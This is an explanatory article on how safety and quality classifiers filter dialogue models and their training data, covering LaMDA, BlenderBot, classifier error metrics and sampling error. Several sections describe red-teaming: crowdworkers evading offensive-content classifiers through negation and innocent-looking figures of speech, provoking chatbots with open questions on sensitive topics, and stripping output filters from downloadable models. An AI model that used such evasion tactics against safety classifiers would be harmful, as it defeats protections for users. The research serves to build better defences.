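# Training and filtering dialogue models with safety and quality classifiers

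## How a classifier is used to filter a dialogue model

A dialogue model is a language model that produces the next message in a conversation. Developers train a neural network on a very large number of human conversations, and it learns their faults as well as their fluency. A common remedy is to add a classifier, a second model that scores a reply in its context for a property such as safety or sensibleness. Paid non-expert raters, called crowdworkers, judge a sample of replies, and the classifier learns to predict their judgements. Developers can then use the classifier to screen the dialogue model's replies, its training data, or both. The best documented cases are Google's LaMDA (2022) and BlenderBot (2020), from Facebook, now Meta.

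Every classifier used as a filter lets some harmful replies through and rejects some harmless ones. The effect of these errors depends on where developers use the classifier. An error made during a conversation affects one reply, while an error made when filtering the training data can affect any reply the model gives afterwards.

### What a model learns by imitation

A training example consists of a context (the messages so far) and the reply that a person actually wrote. The network assigns a probability to every possible next token, a word or piece of a word. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the tokens of the human reply become more probable. For a context *x* and a reply *y* of *T* tokens, it minimises

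$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The training objective does not distinguish a kind reply from a cruel one, because any reply in the corpus is a target. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) explain in *LaMDA* that this is why they did not expect a larger model to be much safer. Its output would still follow the distribution of a corpus that contains both safe and unsafe text.

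Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*, had a small model trained on Reddit continue Reddit conversations, then ran a toxicity classifier over the replies. The classifier flagged 18.5% of the replies that people had written and 17.8% of the model's. On a second set of conversations, friendly chats in which crowdworkers got to know each other, it flagged 3.8% of the human replies but 12.1% of the model's, so the model had carried over toxic language from Reddit. The classifier makes errors, so the true shares may differ.

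Bad advice is hard to spot because it is often politely worded. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, point out that unsound medical advice is not unsafe in the sense that a toxicity classifier measures. They trained a separate classifier to recognise sensitive topics, including medical advice, so that their chatbot could steer away from them.

Dullness has a different source. A system that favours probable replies will tend to say "I don't know", because it fits almost any question. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) wrote a trivial program that answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Crowdworkers judged 70% of its replies sensible, against 62% for DialoGPT, a neural chatbot of the time. Quality ratings therefore usually measure whether a reply is specific to the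 conversation as well as whether it makes sense. Developers also rarely rely on a safety score alone, because a chatbot that dodges every question would easily pass.

### Fine-tuning, candidate replies and crowdworker labels

Pre-training is the first, very large round of training. Fine-tuning continues it on a smaller set of examples that developers choose for some quality they want, and it can use the same loss. Roller and colleagues pre-trained on 1.5 billion Reddit comments, then fine-tuned on four sets of crowdworker conversations, totaling roughly 460,000 utterances, whose writers were told to avoid toxic language. In the small Reddit model, fine-tuning cut the share of flagged replies to Reddit conversations from 17.8% to 9.5%.

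A trained model yields probabilities, so software can draw several different replies to the same message. These are the candidate replies. A setting called temperature controls how varied they are. If the network gives token *i* a raw score *z<sub>i</sub>*, its probability at temperature *T* is

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

A high sampling temperature makes rare words more likely, and a low one favours common words, which are safer and less specific. Adiwardana and colleagues drew 20 candidate replies and sent the one with the highest probability under the model. This raised their quality score by about ten percentage points over drawing a single reply. Drawing 400 made the replies less sensible, so the model's own probability is a limited guide to quality. Another way to choose among the candidates is to use a classifier.

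Developers usually train a classifier by fine-tuning a pre-trained language model on labeled replies. Several crowdworkers rate each reply, and the label is decided by vote. For LaMDA, a reply counted as safe if, for each of Google's safety objectives, at least two of three raters said the reply did not violate it. The trained classifier, which the LaMDA paper calls a discriminator, gives any new reply a score, typically a probability between 0 and 1.

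### One exchange and three uses

Take an invented exchange. A user writes, "My brother failed his driving test again." The dialogue model produces four candidates:

- "He must be an idiot."
- "He should just drive anyway, nobody checks."
- "I don't know."
- "Oh no. Was it the parking?"

**Output filtering** happens during the conversation. Suppose the classifier gives the insult a 0.94 probability of being unsafe, the advice to drive without a licence 0.35, and the other two replies close to zero. The developers have set a rejection threshold of 0.5, so the system rejects only the insult. A quality classifier then ranks the other three replies and puts the question about parking first. The bad advice passed the safety check and was not chosen only because a better reply was available.

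In the simpler two-stage model, the dialogue model produces one reply, and a separate safety classifier can replace it with a stock one. Xu and colleagues built such systems and also ran the classifier on the user's messages. When it flagged a message or a reply, the chatbot either gave a noncommittal apology or produced a non-sequitur, offering to talk about a topic drawn at random from 1,087 that the researchers had judged safe.

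**Data filtering** happens before the dialogue model is trained. Suppose the training data contains the same exchange, taken from a forum where one user complained about a brother and another answered, "He must be an idiot." The classifier scores the example, the developers delete it, and the dialogue model trains on what remains. If another forum user recommended driving anyway, that example scores 0.35 and stays, so training makes the model more likely to give that advice. Xu and colleagues tried two versions. One dropped an example if the classifier flagged either the context or the reply. The other dropped everything by any author with more than 12% of posts flagged.

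Deleting hostile messages from the training data leaves a dialogue model with no examples of how to answer them. Because these models often copy from their context, the model may repeat a user's insult. Roller and colleagues give this as a reason why filtering the training data would not solve the problem on its own.

Xu and colleagues address that with **baked-in safety**. They keep the forum complaint in the training data but replace the reply to it. "He must be an idiot" becomes an offer to change the subject, for example to gardening. After training on many such pairs, the dialogue model changes the subject by itself, so no classifier has to run during the conversation. In a toxic dataset, the rewritten examples could far outnumber the ordinary ones, so Xu and colleagues sampled from the two groups at separately chosen rates.

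Output filtering doesn't change the dialogue model's weights, so the model can produce insults again if the filter is turned off. This matters for a model that anyone can download, since users can remove the filter. However, developers can improve the classifier at any time without changing the dialogue model. Data filtering and baked-in safety do change the weights, because the model trains on different examples, and undoing a mistake means training again. LaMDA is a partial exception among models with output filters because the same network generates and scores replies, so training it to score them also changes the weights it uses to generate them.

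Developers still make this distinction when they test models. For the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), Google ran all its safety tests with the safety filters off, so the results reflect only the model's weights.

### Measuring a classifier's errors

Suppose that a dialogue model has produced 100 replies and that careful readers have settled which are unsafe. A classifier with a fixed threshold sorts them like this:

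| | Rejected | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe replies | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Safe replies | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| All replies | 17 | 83 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of replies that are unsafe before any filtering, here 10%. Recall is the share of unsafe replies that the classifier catches, 8 of 10, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of safe replies that it wrongly rejects, 9 of 90, or 10%. Precision is the share of rejected replies that are unsafe, 8 of 17, or 47%. The residual unsafe rate is the share of passed replies that are unsafe, 2 of 83, or 2.4%.

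F1 combines precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.47 \times 0.80}{0.47 + 0.80} \approx 0.59$$

Xu and colleagues used the F1 score for the unsafe class to decide when to stop training their classifiers. This score is high only when both precision and recall are high.

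Moving the threshold trades one error for the other. If the developers lower it so that the classifier rejects more, it might catch 9 of the 10 unsafe replies and wrongly reject 20 safe ones. Recall rises to 90%, the false-positive rate to 22%, and F1 falls to 0.46. Whether this is worse overall depends on the use, because F1 gives equal weight to a missed threat and a needlessly blocked joke, and few developers would. Xu and colleagues write that in a two-stage model, too many false flags spoil the conversation and too few flags let toxic language into it. A false flag does much less harm when there are a dozen other candidate replies to choose from.

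F1 also depends on the base rate, which varies widely between collections of text. Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016), in *Ex Machina*, had crowdworkers label comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Personal attacks made up 0.9% of a random sample, but 16.9% of comments posted around the time of a block by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for such attacks. If the classifier in the table were used where 1% of replies are unsafe, with the same recall and false-positive rate, its F1 would drop from 0.59 to about 0.14, because false positives would far outnumber true positives. An F1 score from a test set rich in abuse is therefore weak evidence of how well a classifier performs on ordinary conversation.

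### From Wikipedia comments to present practice

The method began with the moderation of comments written by people. Wulczyn and colleagues collected at least ten crowdworker labels for each of 115,737 comments and trained a classifier that predicted the raters' verdict about as well as the pooled judgements of three crowdworkers. Their data later helped to train safety classifiers for chatbots. In January 2020, Adiwardana and colleagues at Google introduced the chatbot Meena. They used a commercial classifier to remove potentially offensive messages from its training data and another classifier layer to screen its candidate replies. Meena ranked the candidates by the model's own probabilities, a method known as sample-and-rank. BlenderBot, which emphasized fine-tuning, followed in April, and Xu and colleagues used it later that year to compare safety methods, including baked-in safety. In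 2022, LaMDA ranked candidates using classifiers trained on crowdworker ratings, and the same classifiers were used to cut 2.5 million turns of dialogue to 800,000 for fine-tuning.

Data filtering of this kind is now routine. According to NVIDIA's technical report *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the company used language models to help write safety examples for fine-tuning, then removed any responses that a content-moderation classifier flagged. It filtered data for the smaller *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) in a similar way. For the chat data of *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA sampled several candidate replies from another company's model and kept the one that a scoring model rated highest. This is close to sample-and-rank, but used to build training data instead of to choose replies during a conversation. The judge is often a general-purpose language model, and *Follow the Gradient* (2026) treats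 removal by such a judge as a standard method of filtering by content. Rewriting is also still used. In *GR-SAP* (2026), correcting the unsafe responses that a safety classifier found produced a safer model than deleting them did.

Labels now come from both people and models. For *Aegis2.0*, a safety dataset from NVIDIA, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) employed 12 annotators and collected at least three judgements per item, with about 74% agreement. The annotators judged whole conversations, so an "unsafe" label might refer only to the user's request, which the chatbot might have refused. In those cases, three language models voted on whether the response itself was harmful. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer classifier trained on in-house human labels, existing public datasets and synthetic examples, which were included partly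 because some material is too harmful or legally restricted for annotators to produce. The paper still reports F1, recall and false-positive rates. The classifier averaged an F1 of 0.83 for unsafe responses on text benchmarks, and its false alarms on harmless images came mostly from scanned documents, which can look like private records.

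## LaMDA: the full procedure and its measured results

LaMDA, short for Language Models for Dialog Applications, is a family of three dialogue models with 2, 8 and 137 billion parameters. Google pre-trained them on 1.56 trillion words, half from conversations on public forums and the rest from web pages, Wikipedia and programming sites. Pre-training the largest model took almost 58 days on 1,024 chips, and fine-tuning it took 36 hours on 64 chips. The human labels used for fine-tuning amounted to less than 0.001% of the pre-training data, and Thoppilan and colleagues regard the progress they made with so few labels as perhaps their most noteworthy result.

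### Safety rules and provocative conversations

Thoppilan and colleagues wrote 22 rules, grouped under three headings, to define which replies raters should label unsafe. Ten rules cover risks of harm, such as instructions for violence, encouragement of self-harm, sexual content and personal information that would help a fraudster. Eight cover unjust treatment of groups, including slurs, dehumanising comparisons and claims that one group is inferior to another. The last four cover misinformation and divisive opinion, such as conspiracy theories and support for a political party.

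The rules also forbid advice about medical problems, taxes and investments. The researchers wrote the rules for American society and presented them as examples, not a complete list.

Google employees, volunteers and crowdworkers, all in the United States, then held three kinds of conversation with a version of LaMDA that had no safety filter. In natural conversations, they could discuss anything. In sensitive conversations, they opened with a subject they considered controversial or uncomfortable. In adversarial conversations, they tried to provoke an unsafe reply at every exchange. Conversations ran for five to ten exchanges. An adversarial conversation stopped at five if LaMDA had already given an unsafe reply and otherwise continued for up to ten, so conversations with no unsafe reply in the first five exchanges could contribute up to twice as many replies.

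This produced 8,000 dialogues with 48,000 turns, an average of six per dialogue. That fits the instructions only if a turn means one chatbot reply, because five exchanges already contain ten messages. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had much larger groups of people re-rate samples of these conversations. They describe the whole collection as adversarial and say that no conversation is longer than five turns, which doesn't match the original account.

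### From several ratings to one label

For each reply, three crowdworkers from a pool of 116 answered "yes", "no" or "maybe" to whether it violated each safety objective. A reply counted as safe only if every objective received at least two "no" answers.

This rule is lenient when raters object to a reply for different reasons. Suppose one rater finds a reply harmful, another finds it biased, and the third sees nothing wrong. On each objective, two of the three raters answered "no", so the reply counts as safe even though two raters objected to it. But the rule is also strict when raters are unsure, because two "maybe" answers on the same objective make a reply unsafe.

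Of 48,348 labelled replies, 41,810 were safe and 6,538 (13.5%) were unsafe. Raters marked 5,570 replies as harmful, 2,560 as biased and 1,260 as misinformation. These add up to more than 6,538 because some replies had more than one fault. The replies came from an unfiltered model talking to people who were often trying to trip it up, so the unsafe share would presumably be lower in ordinary use.

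The quality labels came from a separate collection of 6,400 dialogues on any topic, each 14 to 30 turns long. Five crowdworkers rated each reply, which counted as sensible, specific or interesting if at least three of them said "yes" to that label. The instructions told raters to mark a reply as not sensible if anything seemed off, including a factual error. An interesting reply had to be likely to catch someone's attention. Raters could call a reply specific only if they found it sensible, and interesting only if they also found it specific.

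Thoppilan and colleagues give two sizes for this collection, 121,000 turns in their main text and 61,000 in a summary table. The larger figure is almost exactly twice the smaller, so it probably includes both speakers' messages and the smaller one only the chatbot's. The way Adiwardana and colleagues counted turns for the earlier chatbot Meena supports that reading, since they attributed seven turns of a 14-turn conversation to the chatbot. If that reading is right, about 61,000 replies had quality labels.

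### One network that writes and rates

LaMDA can write and rate replies with one network because a rating can be written as text. An example that teaches the model to write is a context and a reply, such as "What's up?" and "not much.", with a marker between them. An example that teaches it to rate continues with the name of an attribute and a rating, such as "SENSIBLE 1", "INTERESTING 0" or "UNSAFE 0". In the rating examples, the training loss counts only the rating. For a context *x*, a reply *y*, an attribute *a* and a rating *r*, it is

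$$-\log p(r \mid x, y, a)$$

To score a reply for safety, the software adds "UNSAFE" after it and uses the model's probability that the next token is "0" as the score. The model has already processed the conversation and the reply during generation, so each score requires only a few extra tokens. A separate classifier would have to process the whole conversation again.

Using the same network to generate and rate responses may also have a drawback. If the model has learned a false claim about a medicine, it could generate that claim and then rate it as harmless. A separate classifier trained on other data might catch the error. Thoppilan and colleagues did not compare the two arrangements.

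### Choosing a reply

LaMDA ranks the candidate replies that pass its safety threshold by a weighted sum of their quality scores, and sends the one at the top:

$$3 \times P(\text{sensible}) + P(\text{specific}) + P(\text{interesting})$$

The researchers gave sensibleness triple weight because this worked well for all their quality measures. A reply must be sensible to count as specific, and specific to count as interesting, so a nonsensical reply scores zero, one that is only sensible scores three, one that is also specific scores four, and an interesting one scores five. If the model has learned these labels well, a reply therefore gains three times as much from being sensible as from being interesting.

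In an invented example, a user writes that they have just moved to Leeds and don't know anyone. The table shows three candidate responses and their scores. The scores and the safety threshold of 0.80 are also invented.

| Candidate | P(safe) | P(sensible) | P(specific) | P(interesting) | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Good luck." | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 2.91 |
| "Leeds has lots of running clubs. Do you run?" | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 3.66 |
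| "Nor did I, until I fell in the canal." | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 3.17 |

All three pass the safety check, and LaMDA would send the question about running. With equal weights, the canal joke would win by 1.87 to 1.82. Raising the safety threshold to 0.90 would remove the joke. Above the threshold, the safety score doesn't affect which response LaMDA picks, so if the classifier had rated the joke a little more sensible, LaMDA would have sent it even though it had the lowest safety score of the three.

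Thoppilan and colleagues suggest setting different thresholds for different applications, but they don't give the threshold they used.

### Filtering the fine-tuning data

The same classifiers cut 2.5 million turns from the pre-training conversations to 800,000 (32%) for fine-tuning. The researchers used only back-and-forth conversations between two authors, and their stated aim was to raise the proportion of high-quality replies.

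The LaMDA paper does not report how many of the other 1.7 million turns failed on safety and how many on quality. Most of them were probably just dull. When Adiwardana and colleagues asked crowdworkers to answer a fixed set of messages, raters judged only 69% of the answers specific, even though the crowdworkers knew that their replies were part of a test. Any unsafe turns that the classifier missed stayed among the 800,000 that were kept.

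In *ThinkSafe* (2026), the model generates candidate answers to harmful and harmless requests, a safety classifier accepts or rejects each answer, and the model trains on the accepted ones. Sampling the model directly can produce few acceptable refusals of harmful requests, so the method adds an instruction that makes them more common. LaMDA's 800,000 turns, by contrast, were written by people on public forums.

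LaMDA also differs from systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model generates replies and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. LaMDA's training never used its classifier scores as a reward. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), from Anthropic, describes a reinforcement learning system and contrasts it with LaMDA. Anthropic's crowdworkers chose the better of two replies, while LaMDA's rated each reply on its own.

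### The results

Thoppilan and colleagues compared the pre-trained models with two stages of tuning. The first, quality-safety tuning, combines the steps already described: learning to rate responses, training on the 800,000 turns, and filtering and ranking candidates. The full LaMDA also learns to use a search system, a calculator and a translator before it answers. In one example, the model's draft included the claim that the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne had inspired Miró, but he stopped working before her first solo exhibitions. After two searches, the model replaced the claim with a documented fact about her training in Japanese flower arrangement.

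The figures below are percentages. Groundedness is the share of replies with factual claims whose claims a known source supports.

| Model | Sensible | Specific | Interesting | Safe | Grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained, 2B | 76.6 | 46.5 | 10.8 | 84.8 | 45.0 |
| Pre-trained, 8B | 79.1 | 46.5 | 11.3 | 87.5 | 47.1 |
| Pre-trained, 137B | 80.2 | 49.8 | 15.8 | 88.0 | 57.9 |
| Quality-safety tuning, 137B | 92.8 | 77.1 | 23.2 | 94.6 | 67.9 |
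| Full LaMDA, 2B | 81.8 | 74.8 | 23.4 | 93.8 | 53.0 |
| Full LaMDA, 8B | 88.0 | 77.4 | 22.2 | 93.5 | 64.6 |
| Full LaMDA, 137B | 92.3 | 79.0 | 25.7 | 95.2 | 73.2 |

For the largest model, quality-safety tuning cut the share of unsafe replies from 12.0% to 5.4%, and the full LaMDA cut it to 4.8%. SSI, the average of the three quality measures, rose from 48.6 to 64.4 with quality-safety tuning and to 65.7 with the full LaMDA.

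Tuning improved safety far more than increasing model size did. The tuned 2B model scored 93.8 on safety, almost six points above a pre-trained model nearly 70 times as large. Size had a much larger effect on sensibleness, which rose from 81.8 in the smallest tuned model to 92.3 in the largest. Even the best model's safety was still well below that of crowdworkers who had been asked to write safe replies.

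### How much is sampling error

The safety test used 1,458 turns from 1,166 dialogues held out from the adversarial collection. Each model replied to the same contexts, and three crowdworkers judged each reply using the same rule as for the training labels. The reported percentages correspond to about 175 unsafe replies from the pre-trained 137B model, 79 after quality-safety tuning, and 70 from the full LaMDA.

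A different sample of contexts would have given somewhat different numbers. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard formulas for estimating how different. When a share *p* of *n* independent replies is safe, its standard error is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side. To compare two models, one can combine their standard errors as the square root of the sum of their squares. For LaMDA this gives:

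| Comparison at 137B | Difference in safety | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained to quality-safety tuning | +6.6 points | +4.6 to +8.6 |
| Quality-safety tuning to full LaMDA | +0.6 points | −1.0 to +2.2 |

The first gain is far too large to be a sampling accident. The second could easily be one.

Some turns came from the same dialogue, so they were not fully independent. Miller describes a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, where the correct standard error was three times the one that assumed independence. LaMDA's test averaged 1.25 turns per dialogue. If no dialogue supplied more than two, the standard errors could grow by at most 18%, which would leave the first gain intact.

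The models also answered the same contexts, some of which are harder than others for any model. Comparing the models context by context removes this shared difficulty. The paired standard error is smaller than the one used above if the two models' scores are positively correlated. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives the same condition. Calculating the paired error exactly would require the individual ratings. But a gain of 0.6 points would be distinguishable from noise only if the correlation between the two sets of scores were about 0.86 or higher, which would be high for models that sample their replies at random.

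Thoppilan and colleagues write that scaling combined with safety fine-tuning significantly improves safety. The tuned models clearly improve on the pre-trained ones, but the same arithmetic shows that the evidence for an effect of size is weak. Among the tuned models, the 137B version beat the 2B version by only 1.4 points, with an interval from −0.3 to +3.1, and the 8B version scored slightly lower than the 2B one. Sampling error could account for most of these differences.

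Small differences in quality also need to be interpreted with care. Sensibleness fell from 92.8 to 92.3 between the two stages of tuning, which is less than the standard error of the difference, about one point on a test of 1,477 contexts. The true error may be larger. When Adiwardana and colleagues ran the same model through the same test seven times, the average of sensibleness and specificity had a standard deviation of 2 points. Sampling error alone would give about 1 point, so changes in the raters or in how they judged may have added to the variation.

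### What the comparison leaves open

The improvement in safety is statistically significant, but it cannot be attributed to any one part of the procedure. Unlike the pre-trained model, the quality-safety model learned to rate replies, trained on filtered conversations, rejected unsafe candidates, and ranked the rest by quality. Thoppilan and colleagues report only the combined effect of these changes. They do not test output filtering and data filtering separately, and they do not report the classifier's recall or false-positive rate.

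The published results don't show how much of the fall in the unsafe share, from 12.0% to 5.4%, came from output filtering and how much from training on filtered data. Suppose that the filter wrongly rejects 10% of safe candidates and that every candidate is equally likely to be unsafe. If output filtering accounted for the whole reduction, the classifier would need to catch 62% of unsafe candidates. If training on filtered data had already reduced the unsafe share to 8%, the classifier would need to catch only 41%. Many other combinations also fit the published result. The split matters most for a downloadable model, which may run without its output filter.

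The safety and quality tests also used different conversations. The safety test scored replies to provocative messages, while the quality test used the 1,477 contexts built for Meena, which are one to three turns long and mostly small talk about topics such as films and pets. A model that became evasive whenever a conversation turned difficult could therefore do well on both. Most of LaMDA's published replies to provocative questions are not evasive, but those are selected examples.

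The safety test was also close to the training data. Its contexts came from the same collection, under the same instructions, and people had written them to provoke an earlier version of the model, not to find the tuned model's own weak points. Someone looking for those weak points might see it fail on more than 4.8% of attempts, while someone asking about the weather would probably see fewer failures.

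Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that LaMDA's developers did not examine whether tuning imposed an "alignment tax", a loss of ability on other tasks such as answering questions or writing code.

### A polite answer that is still poor

Thoppilan and colleagues give pairs of replies from before and after tuning, and many show a clear improvement. For example, when asked how to get rid of homeless people, the pre-trained model proposed sending them to war, while LaMDA answered that some people will always have bad luck or mental illness and that one can offer to help.

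In a less reassuring pair, a user said they were feeling depressed and asked what to do. The pre-trained model suggested a shower, a walk or a book, then calling a friend, and finally seeing a psychiatrist if nothing else worked. LaMDA recommended a stand-up comedy show on Netflix or YouTube to make the user laugh and forget about it. The tuned reply is friendly, but it leaves out calling a friend and seeing a psychiatrist, the two suggestions most likely to help someone who is seriously ill.

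Such a reply could pass because it contains no insult or dangerous instruction. It is also sensible in the everyday sense and specific to the question, so the ranking formula would reward it. The rules on medical advice might have excluded it, but a rater could reasonably read it as a tip for a bad day. Those rules would also apply to the pre-trained model's better answer, which offers health advice too. A label of safe or unsafe doesn't show which answer is more helpful to a person in distress.

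LaMDA did better on a question about which essential oils to use for a kidney infection. The pre-trained model's entire answer was "Uranium," while LaMDA told the user to see a doctor. Two examples are too few to show how often each kind of answer occurs, but they show that the tuned model did not handle medical questions consistently. The researchers note that some of LaMDA's replies printed in the paper are still problematic.

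### Limits that the developers describe

Thoppilan and colleagues called their work on the safety metric "very early work" and listed several weaknesses. The first was that most participants in the adversarial conversations found common problems and few found unusual ones. The test was unlikely to catch rare harms either, since a harmful reply that occurs once in 10,000 would have about a 14% chance of appearing among the 1,458 test replies. The 48,000 labelled replies would contain about five examples, which is very little for a classifier to learn from. If the harm were grave enough, once in 10,000 would still be far too often for a chatbot with millions of users.

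The researchers also merged all the safety objectives into one score. Among the labelled replies, raters marked 11.5% as harmful and 2.6% as misinformation. A model could halve the first figure, double the second and still receive a better overall score. The score also ignores severity, so a crude joke and instructions for a poisoning each count as one unsafe reply. Developers of a medical service and of a game would want to weight the objectives differently, which a single score doesn't allow.

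Some harms appear only across many replies. The researchers give the example of a model that rarely describes women as chief executives when it talks about management. No individual reply about a male executive breaks a rule, so a rater would be right to pass each one, and even an accurate classifier cannot detect the bias if it scores replies one at a time. Data filtering doesn't fix this either, because it can remove an offensive sentence but leaves the ratio of men to women in the remaining examples mostly unchanged. The labels also miss harms that build up slowly, such as a user's growing dependence on the chatbot, because raters saw only a short conversation and judged each reply on its own.

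## BlenderBot: experiments comparing uses of a safety classifier

LaMDA's published results combine the effects of filtering replies and filtering training data. Xu and colleagues came closer to separating them. They used the same dialogue model, the 2.7-billion-parameter BlenderBot, with an output filter in some systems and baked-in safety in others. They also trained smaller models on filtered data. *Bot-Adversarial Dialogue for Safe Conversational Agents* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2021) reports a later version of the experiments with a second human safety test.

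### Training a classifier on messages that fooled it

All of these systems depend on the quality of the classifier, and people can easily fool one that has learned only from ordinary online abuse. Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, turned this weakness into a way of collecting training data:

1. **Build.** The researchers fine-tuned BERT, a pre-trained language model, to recognise offensive Wikipedia comments. It reached an F1 of 83%.
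2. **Break.** Crowdworkers wrote messages that they considered offensive but that the classifier passed. Offensive meant not "ok to send in a friendly conversation with someone you just met online".
3. **Fix.** The researchers trained a new classifier on these messages along with the old data.
4. **Repeat.** Crowdworkers then had to fool both the original classifier and the newest one.

Each of the three rounds produced 1,000 messages. A crowdworker could score up to five points, with two tries at each. The average score fell from 4.56 in the first round to 1.6 in the third, so the classifier had become much harder to fool.

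People trying to fool the classifier also used fewer obscenities. For comparison, Dinan and colleagues collected 3,000 offensive messages from crowdworkers who were not trying to fool a classifier. About 18% of those messages contained a word from a list of obscenities, compared with less than 3% in every adversarial round. The adversarial messages relied more on negation and on figures of speech such as "snakes hiding in the grass", in which no single word is offensive.

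A classifier trained on the ordinary offensive messages had an F1 of 41.8% on the adversarial ones. Adversarial training raised this to 67.6%. The test favoured the second classifier because the original one had misclassified every test message, and the second had been trained on messages collected in the same way. On Wikipedia comments, adversarial training raised recall from 82% to 86% but lowered precision from 85% to 71%, so a larger share of the flagged comments were harmless.

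In another round, crowdworkers continued a friendly conversation instead of writing a message from scratch. Their average score rose to 2.89, even though they faced the best classifier so far. In one conversation, a person mentions a love of reading and the crowdworker answers, "reading the menu doesnt count", which is an insult only in context. The best classifier's F1 on such replies was 66.4% with the earlier messages as input and 59.0% without them.

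### Provoking a chatbot instead of a classifier

People had written all of these messages, but a chatbot's filter also has to classify the chatbot's own messages. Xu and colleagues therefore asked crowdworkers to talk to several chatbots and provoke them into unsafe replies. The resulting Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset contains 5,784 dialogues with 78,874 messages. About 40% of the messages are offensive, and the chatbots wrote a third of those.

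Many crowdworkers began by swearing, which existing classifiers caught easily. After new instructions suggested asking open questions about sensitive subjects, the chatbots gave more unsafe replies, while the crowdworkers wrote fewer unsafe messages. Unsafe replies also became more common as a conversation went on, probably because crowdworkers learned which messages drew them from that chatbot. About a third of the replies to offensive messages were offensive, compared with 12.9% of replies to safe ones.

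The crowdworker in the conversation estimated what share of the population would consider each reply unsafe, and at least three others rated it later. Xu and colleagues counted a reply as unsafe if the first crowdworker's estimate was at least half, or if at least half of all its raters marked it as unsafe. The first crowdworker alone could therefore make a reply count as unsafe, whereas under LaMDA's rule one rater could not do so if the other two answered "no". Agreement on whether a message was offensive was 0.53 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so even a good classifier could not match every label.

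The new data made a large difference to the classifier. The version trained only on Wikipedia comments and the messages from Dinan and colleagues, which I will call the standard classifier, had an F1 of 61.0% on the new test conversations.

 

More than doubling the classifier's size left its F1 almost unchanged, at 60.7%. Semi-supervised training, which added forum posts and crowdworker chats labelled by an earlier classifier, also made little difference (61.5%). Adding the adversarial chatbot conversations raised F1 to 80.8%. F1 was still 78.3% when the researchers removed the context from those conversations, so most of the gain came from the new kind of message. However, the test conversations came from the same collection as the training data, so the classifier might do less well against people using other tactics.

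Xu and colleagues also tested the safety classifier on 1,811 examples of crowdworkers discussing sensitive topics: politics, religion, drugs, medical advice, and sex or relationships. It flagged only 9.61% of them. Most talk about religion or medicine is harmless, so the unflagged examples are not necessarily mistakes. But the low rate does mean that a classifier trained on abuse does not reliably detect when a conversation has turned to a sensitive topic such as drug doses.

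The researchers trained their topic classifier on Reddit threads, labelling each thread by the forum it appeared in. The classifier recognised 88.5% of the political examples and 70.8% of those about medical advice, but only 32.1% of those about sex or relationships.

### One classifier, two uses

The main comparison used 180 adversarial dialogues, 30 from each of six chatbots. Every system wrote the next reply in each dialogue, and three crowdworkers judged each reply. The later paper repeated the test with 180 comments from the Wikipedia dataset, to cover cruder provocation such as swearing. The table gives the percentage of replies that raters judged safe.

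| System | Adversarial dialogues | Wikipedia comments |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 55.0 | 67.8 |
| Baked-in safety, standard classifier | 75.6 | 99.4 |
| Baked-in safety, semi-supervised classifier | 78.3 | 100.0 |
| Output filter, standard classifier | 87.2 | 98.3 |
| Output filter, semi-supervised classifier | 83.9 | 97.8 |
| Output filter, adversarially trained classifier | 94.4 | 97.8 |
| The same filter plus a topic classifier | 96.6 | not reported |

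With the standard classifier, the output filter scored 87.2% on the adversarial dialogues, and baked-in safety scored 75.6%. Both systems started from the same dialogue model and used the same kind of non-sequitur, so the 11.6-point gap is the closest thing to a direct measure of how much safety developers lose when they train a filter into a model's weights instead of running it.

The unfiltered model gave 81 unsafe replies, the baked-in model 44 and the output-filtered model 23, so baked-in safety achieved about 64% of the output filter's reduction. With the semi-supervised classifier, it achieved about 81%.

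Some loss is to be expected with baked-in safety, because an output filter can examine the reply it is judging, while a baked-in model must decide from the context alone whether to change the subject. Suppose someone on a forum asks a friendly question and gets a cruel answer. The rewriting replaces that answer with a change of subject, so the dialogue model trains on the question and the change of subject without the cruel answer that caused it. At best, it can learn which kinds of message tend to attract cruel answers.

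The model also learned from rewritten conversations between people, few of whom would have been trying to trick a chatbot. This may be why baked-in safety did so well on the Wikipedia comments, where a hostile message is often easy to recognise, but worse on the adversarial dialogues, where the last message might be an innocent-looking question.

### Could something else explain the gap?

With only 180 dialogues, chance is a possible explanation for the gaps. The formulas used for LaMDA give a gap of 11.7 points for the standard classifier, with a 95% interval from 3.7 to 19.6. For the semi-supervised classifier, the gap is 5.6 points, with an interval from −2.5 to 13.6, so that result, taken alone, could be due to chance.

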